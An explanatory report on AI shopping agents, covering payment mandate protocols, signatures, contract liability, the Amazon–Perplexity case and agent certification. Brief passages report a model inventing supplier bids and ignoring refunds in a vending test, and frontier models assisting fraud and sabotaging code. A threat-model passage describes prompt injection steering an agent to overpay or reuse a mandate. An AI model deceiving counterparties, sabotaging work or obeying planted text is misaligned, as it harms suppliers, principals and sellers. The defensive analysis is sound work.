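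Consumer Reports' *Enhancing Trust in Agentic Commerce* describes two prototypes. In the first, a shopper asks for a stainless steel pan, and the agent recommends and buys one that did well in the organisation's tests. In the second, another company's shopping agent pays Consumer Reports to use its blender ratings. Manufacturers don't pay for the ratings, so they can't buy better ones. Consumer Reports would earn money if this way of shopping caught on, but it would have little to gain from recommending a bad blender.

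People already trust lawyers and estate agents whom they can't watch. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, attribute this to fiduciary duties, which require a professional to put the client's interests first, and to ways of holding professionals accountable. Stanford HAI wants a duty of loyalty for consumer agents, particularly in fields such as finance and healthcare. For ordinary shopping, a reasonable minimum would be for the agent to keep to its mandate, keep the buyer's maximum price confidential, and disclose what its developer earns on each option. A buyer would learn much more from "We earn $15 on this pair and would have earned $3 on the other" than from a general notice about commissions.

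An agent's loyalty to its principal should also have limits. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that the model set a record in a simulated vending business while inventing bids from suppliers and ignoring refunds. An invented bid may save the principal money, but at the expense of the supplier deceived into lowering its price. An agent can bargain hard without lying. It may refuse to reveal the most its principal would pay, just as a lawyer may keep a client's secrets but may not forge evidence.

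An agent that puts the law or other people first can still do so badly. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models that assisted fraud and others that sabotaged code. A buying agent that secretly spoiled orders it disapproved of would be as hard to trust as one that helped its principal cheat. If an order is illegal or would defraud someone, the agent should refuse openly and explain why. If the agent merely thinks a lawful purchase is unwise, it should tell its principal, then do what the principal decides.

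## How can a seller verify who sent an agent and what it may spend?

A person can give an agent careful instructions and a firm spending limit, but the shop that receives the agent's order sees neither. If nobody authorised the order, the shop may lose both the goods and the money. Before it ships anything, a cautious seller may therefore ask four questions:

- Which software is this?
- Who is its principal?
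- What did the principal authorise?
- Will the payment arrive?

Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* lists nearly the same questions for merchants, except the one about payment. The questions need separate answers because a well-known agent may be working for a thief who has logged in to somebody else's account, and a genuine customer's agent may order something the customer never allowed. A payment on a stolen card can also go through, and weeks later the card issuer can take the money back from the seller, which is called a chargeback.

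Shops have had poor evidence even of which program they are dealing with. Programs usually identify themselves in a line of text, but Ecommerce Guide's *Agentic Commerce Protocols* points out that any other program can copy that line. Internet addresses don't reliably identify an agent either, because agents run on rented cloud computers that other customers also use.

### What a digital signature proves

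A digital signature is a better form of evidence. It relies on two linked numbers, a private key that the owner keeps secret and a public key that the owner publishes. Software combines the private key with a message to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. If somebody changes a single character of the message, the check fails. The mathematics is designed to make forging a signature impractical without the private key.

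A valid signature shows that the holder of a specific key signed the message. It doesn't show that the message is true. It also doesn't show who the holder is, so the seller needs a trusted list that connects keys to people or companies. An attacker can copy and resend a signed message, so most protocols add an expiry time and a number that works only once.

Signatures are often used with fingerprints, which programmers call hashes. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a document, and it changes if the document does. An agent can commit to an exact cart without repeating its contents by signing a message that contains the cart's fingerprint.

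### Buying one pair of shoes

Suppose a woman asks her agent to buy running shoes for up to $120 by Friday, and doesn't want to approve the final order. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, known as AP2, is meant for purchases like this. Under the current rules, set out in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase would go as follows:

1. The agent drafts a mandate, and a "trusted surface" displays it. This is a screen run by ordinary code, with no language model that could misreport the terms. She approves with her thumbprint, and the software signs two linked documents. One lists the products and shops she accepts, and the other limits the payment to $120 and the date to Friday. Both contain the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use them.
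2. The agent chooses a pair that costs $112 with delivery. The shop signs the cart, which commits it to those terms.
3. The agent signs a statement that it is buying this cart under her mandate. The statement includes the cart's fingerprint.
4. Her wallet provider checks the signatures and compares the price, the shop and the date with her limits. If everything fits, it releases a payment token that works only for this cart.
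5. The shop compares the shoes with her list of products, and its payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this cart.
6. The shop and the processor return signed receipts. Together with the mandates, these form a record that people can consult in a dispute.

Ordinary code has to make all these checks, even if a language model handles the conversation.

The mandate is stricter than her request because version 0.2 has no way to express "running shoes". It can limit the contents of a cart only with a list of shops and a list of product codes, so somebody has to turn her request into codes before she signs. If she sets no product limit, the agent could buy a $120 toaster from any shop on her list.

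In AP2's worked example, the mandate covers one model of limited-edition gold sneaker in women's size 9, from one shop, for at most $200, and it expires after an hour. Nineteen seconds after the mandate is created, the agent buys the sneakers for $199. Such a narrow mandate leaves the agent little room for error, but the person has already chosen the shoes and the shop. Developers can define looser limits, such as "any shoe by this brand". A shop whose software doesn't recognise the new limit must refuse the mandate, though it can ask the customer to come back and approve the cart herself.

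### Testing the mandate

A thief who copies the woman's signed mandate from a badly protected server can't sign a purchase under it without the agent's private key, and can't use a stolen payment token for any other cart. A thief who takes over the agent and its key can buy the shoes she allowed, and might receive them, because none of the limits in version 0.2 covers the delivery address. A thief who can approve mandates on her phone could do much more damage, because every new mandate would carry a valid signature.

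A shop might instead manipulate the agent with a prompt injection. Google's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent this, so they treat every agent as a possible attacker and aim only to limit how bad the result can be. If planted text leads the agent to try to pay $300, or to pay a shop that isn't on her list, the wallet provider refuses the payment. But it won't stop the purchase if the text steers the agent to the worst shoe on the list.

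A manipulated agent could still exceed that limit by using one mandate at several shops at once. If five shops each accepted an order at the limit, she would owe $600. The rules forbid an agent to try a second purchase until it has a receipt rejecting the first, but a manipulated agent might ignore them. Google suggests enforcing this rule in code that the language model can't influence. Wallet providers and card networks may also refuse overlapping purchases, though version 0.2 doesn't require them to. Requiring this would be sensible, since the wallet provider is well placed to notice an agent using a mandate twice.

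Signatures work best against an altered cart. If the shop raises the price from $112 to $118 after the agent has signed, the fingerprint changes and the agent's statement no longer matches. If the shop adds socks before the agent signs, the cart fails the check too, because a product list allows no extra items. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, which explains how mandates fit into Google's wider shopping protocol, adds that the signature on the purchase also covers the shop's signature. This protects an honest shop from a customer who later claims to have agreed to a lower price. A dishonest shop can still sign a cart and send fake shoes, or nothing, although its signature makes it easier to prove what it promised.

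Finally, suppose the agent buys a $112 pair from her list, and the shoes have too little cushioning for her. The shop, the product and the price were all allowed, and nobody altered the cart. Every check would have passed, because the mandate doesn't cover cushioning. A stricter mandate would have helped only if she had thought to include it. Who should pay for such a mistake is partly a legal question, and Ecommerce Guide found no published rule on it.

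The signed record may even weaken her complaint. The agent inferred what she wanted when it drafted the mandate, although Google calls its principle "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action". If the agent listed trail shoes instead of road shoes and she tapped "approve" without reading, the record would contain valid proof that she authorised the wrong shoes.

### How the main protocols differ

AP2 mainly covers what the principal authorised. Google left identifying trusted agents to other systems, such as Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol. An agent's developer registers its public key with Visa, and the agent then signs its requests to a shop's website, marking each as browsing or paying. Lohe and Allen, in *Securing agentic commerce*, describe seven checks that Cloudflare can run on each request for the shop. They include looking up the key, checking the expiry time and rejecting requests that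 reuse a recent one-time number. Mastercard's Agent Pay uses the same method.

According to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, the agent can also tell the shop whether the customer already has an account there, and can include payment details. A valid signature shows that Visa has registered the agent, but a registered agent can still be manipulated by prompt injection. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* therefore goes too far in promising merchants that a valid signature means the request comes from a trustworthy source.

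The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) is mainly a way to check out and pay. Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* credits it to Stripe, OpenAI and Meta, and dates the latest version April 17, 2026. The shop receives a single-use payment token with a maximum amount and an expiry time, and charges it through its own payment provider. The token's limit binds the shop, unlike a limit held only in the agent's app, which binds only the agent. xpay's *ACP — Agentic Commerce Protocol* notes that ACP doesn't require agents to sign their requests, so a shop depends on the platform to confirm which agent is calling.

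The payment protocol x402 helps a seller only with payment, and the identity registry ERC-8004 helps only with identity. An agent using x402 signs a transfer, usually in a digital currency tied to the dollar. The seller can wait for the money before supplying anything, so it hardly needs to know who the buyer is. The buyer can't reverse the payment if the goods are bad, so x402 suits a data file that costs a few cents better than a pair of shoes. ERC-8004 lets an agent's owner prove control of an entry in a public registry. A seller can use the entry to recognize an agent it dealt with last week, but it may not learn who is behind the agent, because anyone can create an entry.

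| Protocol | What it mainly proves | Who is responsible | Use in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | The principal approved these limits | Shop, wallet provider and processor must each make checks; the payment networks decide disputes | Version 0.2, with sample programs that simulate the payment |
| ACP | The shop may charge up to a set amount | The shop handles refunds and chargebacks | Early pilots, in decline |
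| Trusted Agent Protocol | A Visa-registered agent sent the request | Visa approves agents; the shop decides which to admit | Published in October 2025; public figures on its use are scarce |
| x402 | The payer controls the money | The buyer bears most of the risk after paying | Available in developers' tools, including Cloudflare's |
| ERC-8004 | The same registered agent has returned | Nobody has to vouch for the agent | Draft standard |

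ACP has had the clearest test with real shops, and it went badly. It supported Instant Checkout, a feature for buying inside ChatGPT. Eco's *Agentic Commerce Protocol Explained* reports that the feature closed in March 2026 after only about a dozen merchants on the e-commerce platform Shopify had adopted it. Lumar's *ACP*, last checked in November, reports that the protocol's adoption is at the early pilot stage and receding. In October, Lumar looked for the file a site can publish to tell agents it supports ACP, and found no shop that had one.

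Agents can also buy through ordinary card payments. A shop that receives a single-use card from Stripe's wallet may not know that an agent placed the order. When a person approves each total, existing card checks still mostly work, and according to Google's documentation, an ordinary checkout can often replace AP2. Signed mandates become much more useful when no person is present to approve the purchase, which was still rare in consumer shopping in 2026.

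### Standards for budgets and withdrawn authority

The companies behind these protocols are now trying to combine them. In April 2026, FIDO Alliance (2026) announced one working group on how people delegate tasks to agents, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI. Another, chaired by Mastercard and Visa, covers payments. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* explains that the donation should keep AP2 independent of any one platform. Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent, which it had developed with Google.

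Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, says that AP2 defines how people express their consent and how companies pass it on, and that Verifiable Intent turns that consent into evidence a bank or shop can check without relying on another company's private logs. Both contributions are starting points for the working groups, which can still change them.

A signature alone can't enforce a spending limit shared across several sellers. Suppose a mandate allows an agent to spend a total of $200 a month across ten shops. Each shop can verify the signature, but none knows what the agent has spent elsewhere. If each shop allowed the full amount, the agent could spend $2,000 a month. Somebody has to keep a running total, which is simple when every payment goes through one wallet provider and harder when the agent can use several.

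Withdrawing authority is difficult for a similar reason. If the woman changes her mind on Tuesday, her signed mandate still looks valid on Wednesday. Google recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish its task, but an agent told to wait for a price to drop may need weeks.

In September 2026, EMVCo, which writes the global specifications for card payments, proposed a shared record of what customers have authorised. Companies involved in a payment could consult and update it before, during and after the purchase. In principle, they could use it to track spending and to see that a customer had cancelled. EMVCo may later add ways to identify the agent and to mark a payment as made by one. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* stresses that the draft is only a consultation and that nobody has to adopt it.

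### Who vouches for the person and the agent?

In 2025, Tobin South and colleagues proposed authenticated delegation, a system for verifying agents that do any kind of task, including ones that involve no payment. It extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, which let people sign in to one service with an account from another and give apps limited access to their data. The system uses three linked tokens. One identifies the person, one identifies the agent, and one records what the person has allowed the agent to do. Because the tokens are separate, a person could dismiss their shopping agent without affecting the agent that books their travel or their own identity.

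South and colleagues also propose translating plain-language permissions into formal rules that people can inspect. This would make a mandate easier to write, but the translation could introduce errors, such as changing permission to buy road shoes into permission to buy trail shoes, so the person would still have to read the rules.

Alan Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024 that each running copy of an AI system should have its own ID, linked to information such as who runs the system, what certifications it holds and which incidents it has been involved in. A thousand customers may be using the same model at once, so a shop that gets absurd orders from one agent needs to know which copy to block and whom to call. Chan and colleagues think the case for IDs is strongest where AI systems can have a large impact, such as in financial transactions. But an ID doesn't prove that an agent works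 well, and a reputation attached to an ID deters cheating only if a new ID is hard to get.

Someone also has to confirm that a real person approved the mandate. Under AP2, an independent issuer, such as a bank, can give the woman a credential that she can use with any agent, or the agent's developer can vouch for her approval. Relying on the developer is simpler to arrange, but a shop must then decide whether to trust each developer. If a developer loses its signing key or skips the approval screen, shops could also receive valid mandates that no customer has seen. An independent credential is safer for customers, and it also helps small developers because a shop doesn't need to have heard of them.

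Neither method covers chains of agents yet. Version 0.2 doesn't specify how one agent can pass a mandate to another, so it gives little guidance when a task buyer hires a second agent to buy data.

### What shops and banks would learn

Better proof can reduce the customer's privacy. Using the same credential for every purchase would link a person's purchases of shoes, medicines and political books. Browsing could also become less private. People can look around most online shops without logging in, but Lohe and Allen describe agents that sign their browsing requests on behalf of a specific Visa cardholder. A shop that recognised the customer from the first page could look up what she had paid before. In Alavi and Nozari's experiment, a seller could already use the way an agent shopped to estimate what its buyer would pay.

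Selective disclosure reduces this problem by letting an agent reveal part of a signed document and hide the rest. The software replaces each item that might stay hidden with a fingerprint computed from the item and some random text, then signs the fingerprints. To reveal an item, the agent sends the shop the item and its random text, and the shop recomputes the fingerprint to check that it matches one in the signed document. The random text prevents a shop from identifying hidden items by computing fingerprints for likely guesses, such as its competitors' names, and seeing which ones match.

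Suppose the woman's mandate lists four shops and ten pairs of shoes. The shop where the agent buys needs to see only its own name and the chosen pair. But the shop could still count the fingerprints, and a list with only one shop would reveal that the agent couldn't go anywhere else. The trusted surface can therefore add decoy fingerprints that match no real entry.

AP2 also splits the information between companies. The shop receives the mandate about the shoes, while the wallet provider and the payment processor receive the one about the money. The wallet provider learns that she paid $112 to a shoe shop, much as her bank does today, and the shop doesn't need to learn that her limit was $120. But a shop that processes its own payments may see her limit. By then it has signed a cart at $112, but it could remember the limit for her next order.

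Even with selective disclosure, two shops that compare records may recognise the same customer by her credential's signature and key, unless her wallet uses a new credential each time. Her delivery address identifies her too. The cart's fingerprint appears in both mandates so that investigators can match them in a dispute, but companies that agreed to share their records could match them in the same way. EMVCo's shared record could reveal more, because it might include purchases she allowed but never made.

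A shoe shop can accept an order if it has proof that a wallet provider knows the customer, that she authorised the order and that the money will arrive. It also needs a delivery address, but it doesn't need a credential that identifies her at other shops. A landlord or a pharmacy has better reason to ask who she is, and her agent could reveal her identity for that transaction only.

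## Who is bound when an agent buys, and may a platform turn agents away?

A seller can confirm that a customer authorised an agent's order and still face a dispute over what the agent bought. Suppose a man asks his agent to book a refundable hotel room because his trip may be cancelled. The hotel offers a refundable room for $220 and the same room without refunds for $200. The agent books the $200 room with the man's card. The trip is cancelled, and the hotel keeps the $200.

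In most places the man has a contract with the hotel and few ways out of it. The agent's developer could have prevented the mistake most easily, but the law often gives the man little help in recovering his money from the developer. The law is less settled on whether a website has to admit his agent, which Amazon and the AI company Perplexity are disputing in a lawsuit.

### The contract usually stands

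Every American state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute. Under section 14, two programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The hotel's booking software and the man's agent both count as "electronic agents" under the statute, so he can't escape the booking just because he never saw it. Section 14 leaves the terms to ordinary contract law, under which they generally depend on what each side's conduct reasonably conveyed to the other. In this case, the hotel received an order for a nonrefundable $200 room.

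UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), which the UN's trade law commission wrote for countries to enact, leads to the same answer. Under Article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they haven't, each action counts as that of the person who uses the system for that purpose, and an unexpected outcome alone doesn't change this. The text has no legal force in a country that hasn't enacted it.

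The outcome might be different if a human assistant had booked the room. In agency law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else and under that person's control. If the assistant had no authority to book a non-refundable room, the hotel could hold the man to the booking only if he had led the hotel to believe the assistant had that authority, or had later accepted the booking. Otherwise, the hotel could seek compensation from the assistant. If the man had to pay, he could seek compensation from the assistant for ignoring his instructions.

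Software can't agree to anything, own money or be sued, so American agency law treats it as a tool of whoever uses it. The user therefore bears the risk of its mistakes, much as if they had clicked on the wrong hotel room themselves. The company that develops the software can be a legal agent, as a travel agency sometimes is, but it has good reason to describe itself in its terms of service as a software supplier.

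The same approach can help buyers when a seller's software makes the mistake. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. If the hotel's selling agent had described the $200 room as refundable, the man would have a strong claim.

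### Can he undo the booking?

Section 10 of the American statute lets a person cancel an order made by mistake on an automated system, if the system gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. The person must report the mistake promptly and return anything received without having benefited from it. This probably won't help the man, because the section covers an error "made by the individual", and his agent made this one. Most booking sites also show a summary before payment, which gives the customer a chance to correct the order, even if only the agent sees it.

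Otherwise, he must rely on the general law of mistake. A court is much more likely to release one side from a contract if the other side knew or should have known about the mistake. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court applied a version of this test to software. After a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, B2C2's trading program sold ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and the court held that doing so broke its contract. Programs don't know anything, so the judges asked what B2C2's programmer had known, and found that he hadn't set out to exploit a mistake.

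A hotel normally doesn't know that a customer wanted a refundable room. It could know if the agent presented a signed mandate that allowed only refundable rooms, because the hotel's software could check the booking against the mandate. Under a similar test in Article 8 of the UN text, the hotel couldn't rely on the booking if the customer could not reasonably have expected it and the hotel knew, or should have known, that he didn't expect it.

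Some laws let customers cancel without proving a mistake. In California, a customer who books a hotel at least 72 hours before check-in can generally cancel for free within 24 hours of booking. That would help the man if he noticed the mistake in his confirmation email the same evening, but not two weeks later.

European consumers can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, and since June 2026 sellers in the EU have had to provide an online withdrawal function. This right would normally cover a television bought by an agent, but in both the EU and the UK it excludes a hotel room booked for specific dates, because the hotel may be unable to sell the room again.

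Under EU law, though, a customer isn't bound unless the button that completes the order makes clear that they will have to pay. In 2022, the EU's top court considered the case of a man who reserved four rooms through Booking.com by clicking "complete booking", then didn't turn up. The hotel charged him €2,240. The court held that only the words on the button count, and left a German court to decide whether these were clear enough. It is uncertain how such a rule applies when software clicks the button, since the customer never sees the warning.

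Official guidance covers businesses that use agents in more detail than consumers who do. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), from the CMA, Britain's competition and consumer regulator, is written for companies whose agents answer queries, process refunds or recommend products. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that a business is responsible for its agent even if another company designed or supplied it. For consumers' own agents, the closest European equivalent is a set of non-binding model rules on digital assistants, which the European Law Institute, an independent association of lawyers, adopted in 2025 (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, 2026).

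### Who else might pay?

The man's card company probably won't have to refund him. American law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card at $50, but this charge was probably authorised, because he gave the agent his card to book a room. He also can't complain that the hotel failed to deliver, because it offered the room the agent ordered.

A claim against the developer is more promising but still difficult. The developer's terms may exclude liability for wrong purchases, and American courts are often reluctant to award damages for negligence when the only harm is lost money. The EU's new product liability rules cover software sold from December 9, 2026, but they compensate for injury, damaged property and lost data, so they wouldn't cover the $200. EU rules on digital services require an agent to work as described, even if the user provides personal data instead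 of paying. The remedies include a price reduction, which doesn't help a user who paid nothing, and national law governs compensation for further losses.

### Who should bear the loss?

Economists usually recommend placing a loss on whoever can prevent it most cheaply or, if nobody can prevent it, on whoever can best insure against it. Suppose people use one developer's agent to book a million refundable rooms a year, and 1% of the time it books a non-refundable room by mistake. One traveller in five cancels. A non-refundable room costs $200 whether or not the traveller cancels, while a refundable one costs an average of 0.8 × $220, or $176. Each error therefore costs the traveller an average of $24, and the 10,000 errors a year cost $240,000.

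If each traveller spent 25 cents' worth of attention checking the cancellation terms, the checks would cost $250,000, slightly more than all the errors cost. If the developer instead spent $50,000 on ordinary code that compared the room's terms with the request and caught 90% of the errors, travellers would save $216,000. Hotels could help by publishing their cancellation terms in a form that agents can read reliably, but they have little reason to, because they keep the money from these mistakes.

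| Who bears the loss | What this encourages | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Clear instructions | The buyer can't fix the agent |
| Hotel | Clearer terms and short free cancellation periods | Buyers could blame their agents whenever plans change |
| Developer | Testing and automatic checks | Someone must prove what the buyer asked for |
| Payment provider | Refusing payments that break a mandate | It may not see the room's terms |

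The developer can also insure travellers cheaply. With the check installed, 1,000 wrong bookings would remain, and about 200 of those travellers would cancel. Refunding them would cost $40,000, or 4 cents per booking. But one model's errors can happen all at once. If a faulty update got every booking wrong for a day, refunds would cost about $110,000, nearly three times the normal annual amount. A small developer might need outside insurance for that.

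Making hotels pay would have a worse side effect, because anyone whose trip fell through could claim to have asked for a refundable room. Customers would then get the benefits of the refundable $220 room for $200, and hotels would stop offering the $200 room. Developers would face false claims too, but they can keep a record of the request, ideally one that neither they nor the customer can alter.

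The best rule for ordinary purchases is probably to uphold the contract with the seller and make the developer compensate the buyer when the record shows that the agent ignored a clear instruction. The buyer should bear the loss if the instruction was vague, and the seller should bear it if it hid a term or accepted an order that visibly violated the agent's mandate. Developers would recover the cost through their prices, but a few cents per booking is unlikely to put people off using agents.

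### Amazon against Perplexity

The man's agent can book only if the website lets it in. A site might forbid agents in its terms, block them, or cancel their orders. The best-known court case so far concerns Comet, a web browser that Perplexity released in 2025. Comet includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's account. It takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next.

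Before the release, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that its agents weren't welcome. In a letter that October, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser and demanded that agents act openly in its store. It sued in November. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) quotes Amazon's argument that trespass is no less unlawful when it "involves code rather than a lockpick". Perplexity called the legal threats bullying.

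Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. To win under the federal law, it had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation, obtained information, and caused losses of at least $5,000 in a year. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found strong evidence of a violation and issued a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the order barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and required the company to destroy the data the agents had collected. Chesney relied on a 2016 case in which Facebook successfully sued a company that used its site with users' permission. An appeals court suspended the order before it took effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity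 AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports.

On August 4, the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). The three judges held that "access" means entering a computer system, and that on these facts the user, with the assistant's help, had entered Amazon's. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary customers criminals for using Comet. They called the assistant "a tool, not a person" when interpreting the word "whoever" in a hacking law, but the ruling doesn't decide who is responsible for an agent's contracts.

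The ruling is also narrow in other ways. It concerned a temporary order, and the judges left open whether different evidence might show that Perplexity controls the assistant closely enough to count as entering Amazon's system itself. An agent that runs on its developer's servers and logs in from there would be harder to defend, because the developer's computers would contact the shop directly. The judges also said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

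Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider, but the court refused. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the ruling remained in place on September 10. On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the lower court that relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges. Courts rarely settle such claims within three months, so the main question was probably still open in early December. Perplexity could keep operating in the meantime, but no court had established a general right to shop through an agent.

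Amazon had meanwhile started blocking Meta's agent, Muse. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Muse users saw a message that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. In practice, relying on these conditions puts customers at more risk than the hacking claim did, because they themselves accepted the conditions and Amazon could close their accounts.

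### A right to delegate

American law usually lets a shop decide whom to deal with. Zhang and Xu (2026) argue in *Delegation Rights* that a user's agent deserves different treatment from an outside company seeking access for itself, because the user already has permission to search, buy and cancel through the account. The only dispute is whether the user must do these things by hand.

The proposed right has four limits. The user can withdraw it at any time. The agent acts as the user's representative and doesn't become a new account holder. It can't do anything the user couldn't. And the right covers only how the user exercises existing privileges, so a shop that has banned someone needn't admit that person's agent. The right also doesn't allow an agent to collect data in bulk, get past tests designed to keep out bots, or evade payment checks.

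Zhang and Xu model a user, an agent developer and a platform that each invest in making delegation work. The user sets up instructions, the developer adapts the agent to the site, and the platform builds security. They can't write a contract covering everything that might happen, so they bargain over the gains after investing. The model divides the gains by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds across every order in which the three could join.

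Suppose delegated shopping creates $90 of value and adapting the agent costs the developer $32. If the platform can block the agent, the shopper, the developer and the platform must all agree before any of that value is created, so each gets $30. The developer foresees a $2 loss and doesn't adapt the agent. Economists call this a hold-up problem, because the platform can demand a share of the gains after the developer has spent money it can't recover.

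Now suppose the user has a right to delegate, and the user and developer could create $60 of value without the platform's cooperation. The platform adds $30 if it joins last and nothing otherwise, which averages $10 across the possible orders of joining. The user and developer get $40 each, so the developer builds the agent. But suppose the agent causes $20 of harm to the platform and its other customers through fraud or leaked data. The developer could prevent this harm for $5 but has no reason to, because it doesn't bear the harm.

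Zhang and Xu's solution is "certified delegation", under which the platform must admit agents that meet a verifiable standard and may refuse the rest. If the standard requires the $5 safety measure, the developer still earns $3.

| Who controls delegation | Is the agent built? | Total gain after costs and harm |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | No | $0 |
| User | Yes | $38 |
| User, if the agent is certified | Yes | $53 |

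The ranking depends on the numbers. If meeting the standard cost $10, the developer would stay out and everyone would lose the gains. If the agent caused $70 of harm that nobody could prevent, letting the platform block it would be better. Zhang and Xu accept that platform control may suit services where privacy or identity matters most, such as social networks. Their simulations use assumed values and don't estimate what Amazon or its customers would gain.

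### The platforms' objections

Amazon's most serious objection is about security, though Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reports that Amazon also cited privacy and transparency. Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, while Meta says Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them. An agent's odd browsing could also make it harder for a shop to spot a thief. These risks are real in principle, but Amazon's evidence against Comet was weak. According to the Ninth Circuit, only one of the risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and it wasn't Amazon.

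Asking agents to identify themselves is reasonable, but an agent that does so is easy to block. Perplexity had an obvious motive not to label Comet's assistant, because Amazon had already refused it permission. A rule that required agents to identify themselves and stopped shops from rejecting them merely for being automated would remove that motive.

Platforms can also argue that they won't invest in a service they can't control. The example above gives this some support, because the platform's share falls from $30 to $10 when users can delegate freely. If the platform had to spend $15 on fraud detection, the service would no longer be worth running. Amazon's spokesperson said shopping agents are like food delivery apps, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is imperfect because a delivery app puts its own service between the restaurant and the diner,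 while Comet's assistant orders through the customer's existing account.

Shopping agents could also reduce Amazon's advertising revenue, which was about $56 billion in 2024. According to FindLaw, Perplexity argued that Amazon cared more about shoppers seeing fewer adverts than about security. Amazon denied this and said it feared a "degraded shopping experience". Amazon also launched its own AI agents in 2025, so it has a rival product to protect. Losing advertising revenue doesn't in itself harm buyers, and an agent that ignores adverts may choose better. But if adverts help pay for reviews, search and delivery, someone else has to cover those costs.

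Amazon could charge for agents' orders to cover the losses they cause. If it loses $2 of advertising income when an agent buys headphones, a $2 fee would replace that income, and customers who valued the agent's help at more than $2 would still use one. Blocking agents would deny those customers that help. The fee would need a limit, however, because a platform that could raise it to $10 after developers had adapted their agents would recreate the hold-up problem.

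## What can a certificate for a buying agent prove?

If shops had to admit certified agents, as Zhang and Xu propose, they would need to know how far to rely on the certificate. A certificate is a third party's statement that an agent met a stated standard under stated conditions. Its signature can prove who issued it and that nobody has altered it. How well the certificate predicts whether the agent will buy well depends on how the certifier tested the agent and what has changed since.

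### Five blanks to fill in

A certificate for a buying agent tells buyers little unless it states which system was certified, for which task, against which standard, under which conditions, and until when. For example, a certificate might cover version 4.2 of an agent that reorders groceries for up to $150 a week. It might state that the agent never exceeded its spending limit in 3,000 trials, all in English and at three named supermarkets, and that the certificate expires on March 1. A developer can swap the model and keep the certificate if it doesn't specify the version, or advertise a grocery agent as certified to book holidays if it doesn't specify the task.

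Existing proposals specify some parts of a certificate better than others. *AgentDID* (2026), a paper on identity documents for agents, includes a sample certificate that specifies its testing standard in detail. It gives the version of a general test called AgentBench, an overall score of 0.785 out of 1, and a score of 0.75 for web shopping. But it doesn't identify the agent's model or give an expiry date, and a shop couldn't tell from the 0.75 what the agent gets wrong. The sample's fingerprint of the test data also begins with the same seven characters as the fingerprint of an empty file. This is presumably a placeholder, but a real certificate with the same entry could still have a valid signature.

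*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) specifies the system more carefully. Its certificates record the model's provider, name and version, start and end dates, and a fingerprint of the agent's tools. Software recomputes the fingerprint while the agent runs and cuts off access if the fingerprint has changed. If a tool's code is secret, the fingerprint covers only its public description, so the owner could change how the tool works without being noticed. The check also deliberately ignores the agent's memories. This makes sense when an agent has learned that a household likes oat milk, but the agent would also keep its certificate if a seller planted a false memory about the household's favourite brand.

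The certificate in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) ties one version of an agent to its test evidence. It also defines an "operational envelope", which includes the actions the agent may take, the subjects it may deal with, and the safety and regulatory rules it must follow.

### Four claims and the evidence for them

A certificate for a buying agent might support any of four claims: that the principal authorised a purchase, that only permitted data were used, that the stated program ran, or that the outcome served the principal. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) separates evidence in a similar way, because proving one claim doesn't prove the others.

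Attestation provides signed evidence that a stated fact is true. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that a business can use this evidence without taking the issuer's word. Testing and audits also provide evidence, and they build confidence in how an agent behaves.

| Claim | What attestation can show | What testing can show | What neither can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| The principal authorised this | Somebody with the right key signed these limits | How often the agent drafts limits that match a request | Whether this principal read and meant them |
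| Only permitted data were used | Which declared data entered the program | Whether forbidden details change the agent's choices | That nobody copied the data elsewhere |
| The stated program ran | The running program matches the tested one | Little, since a different program could behave alike | That the chip's maker has kept its keys safe |
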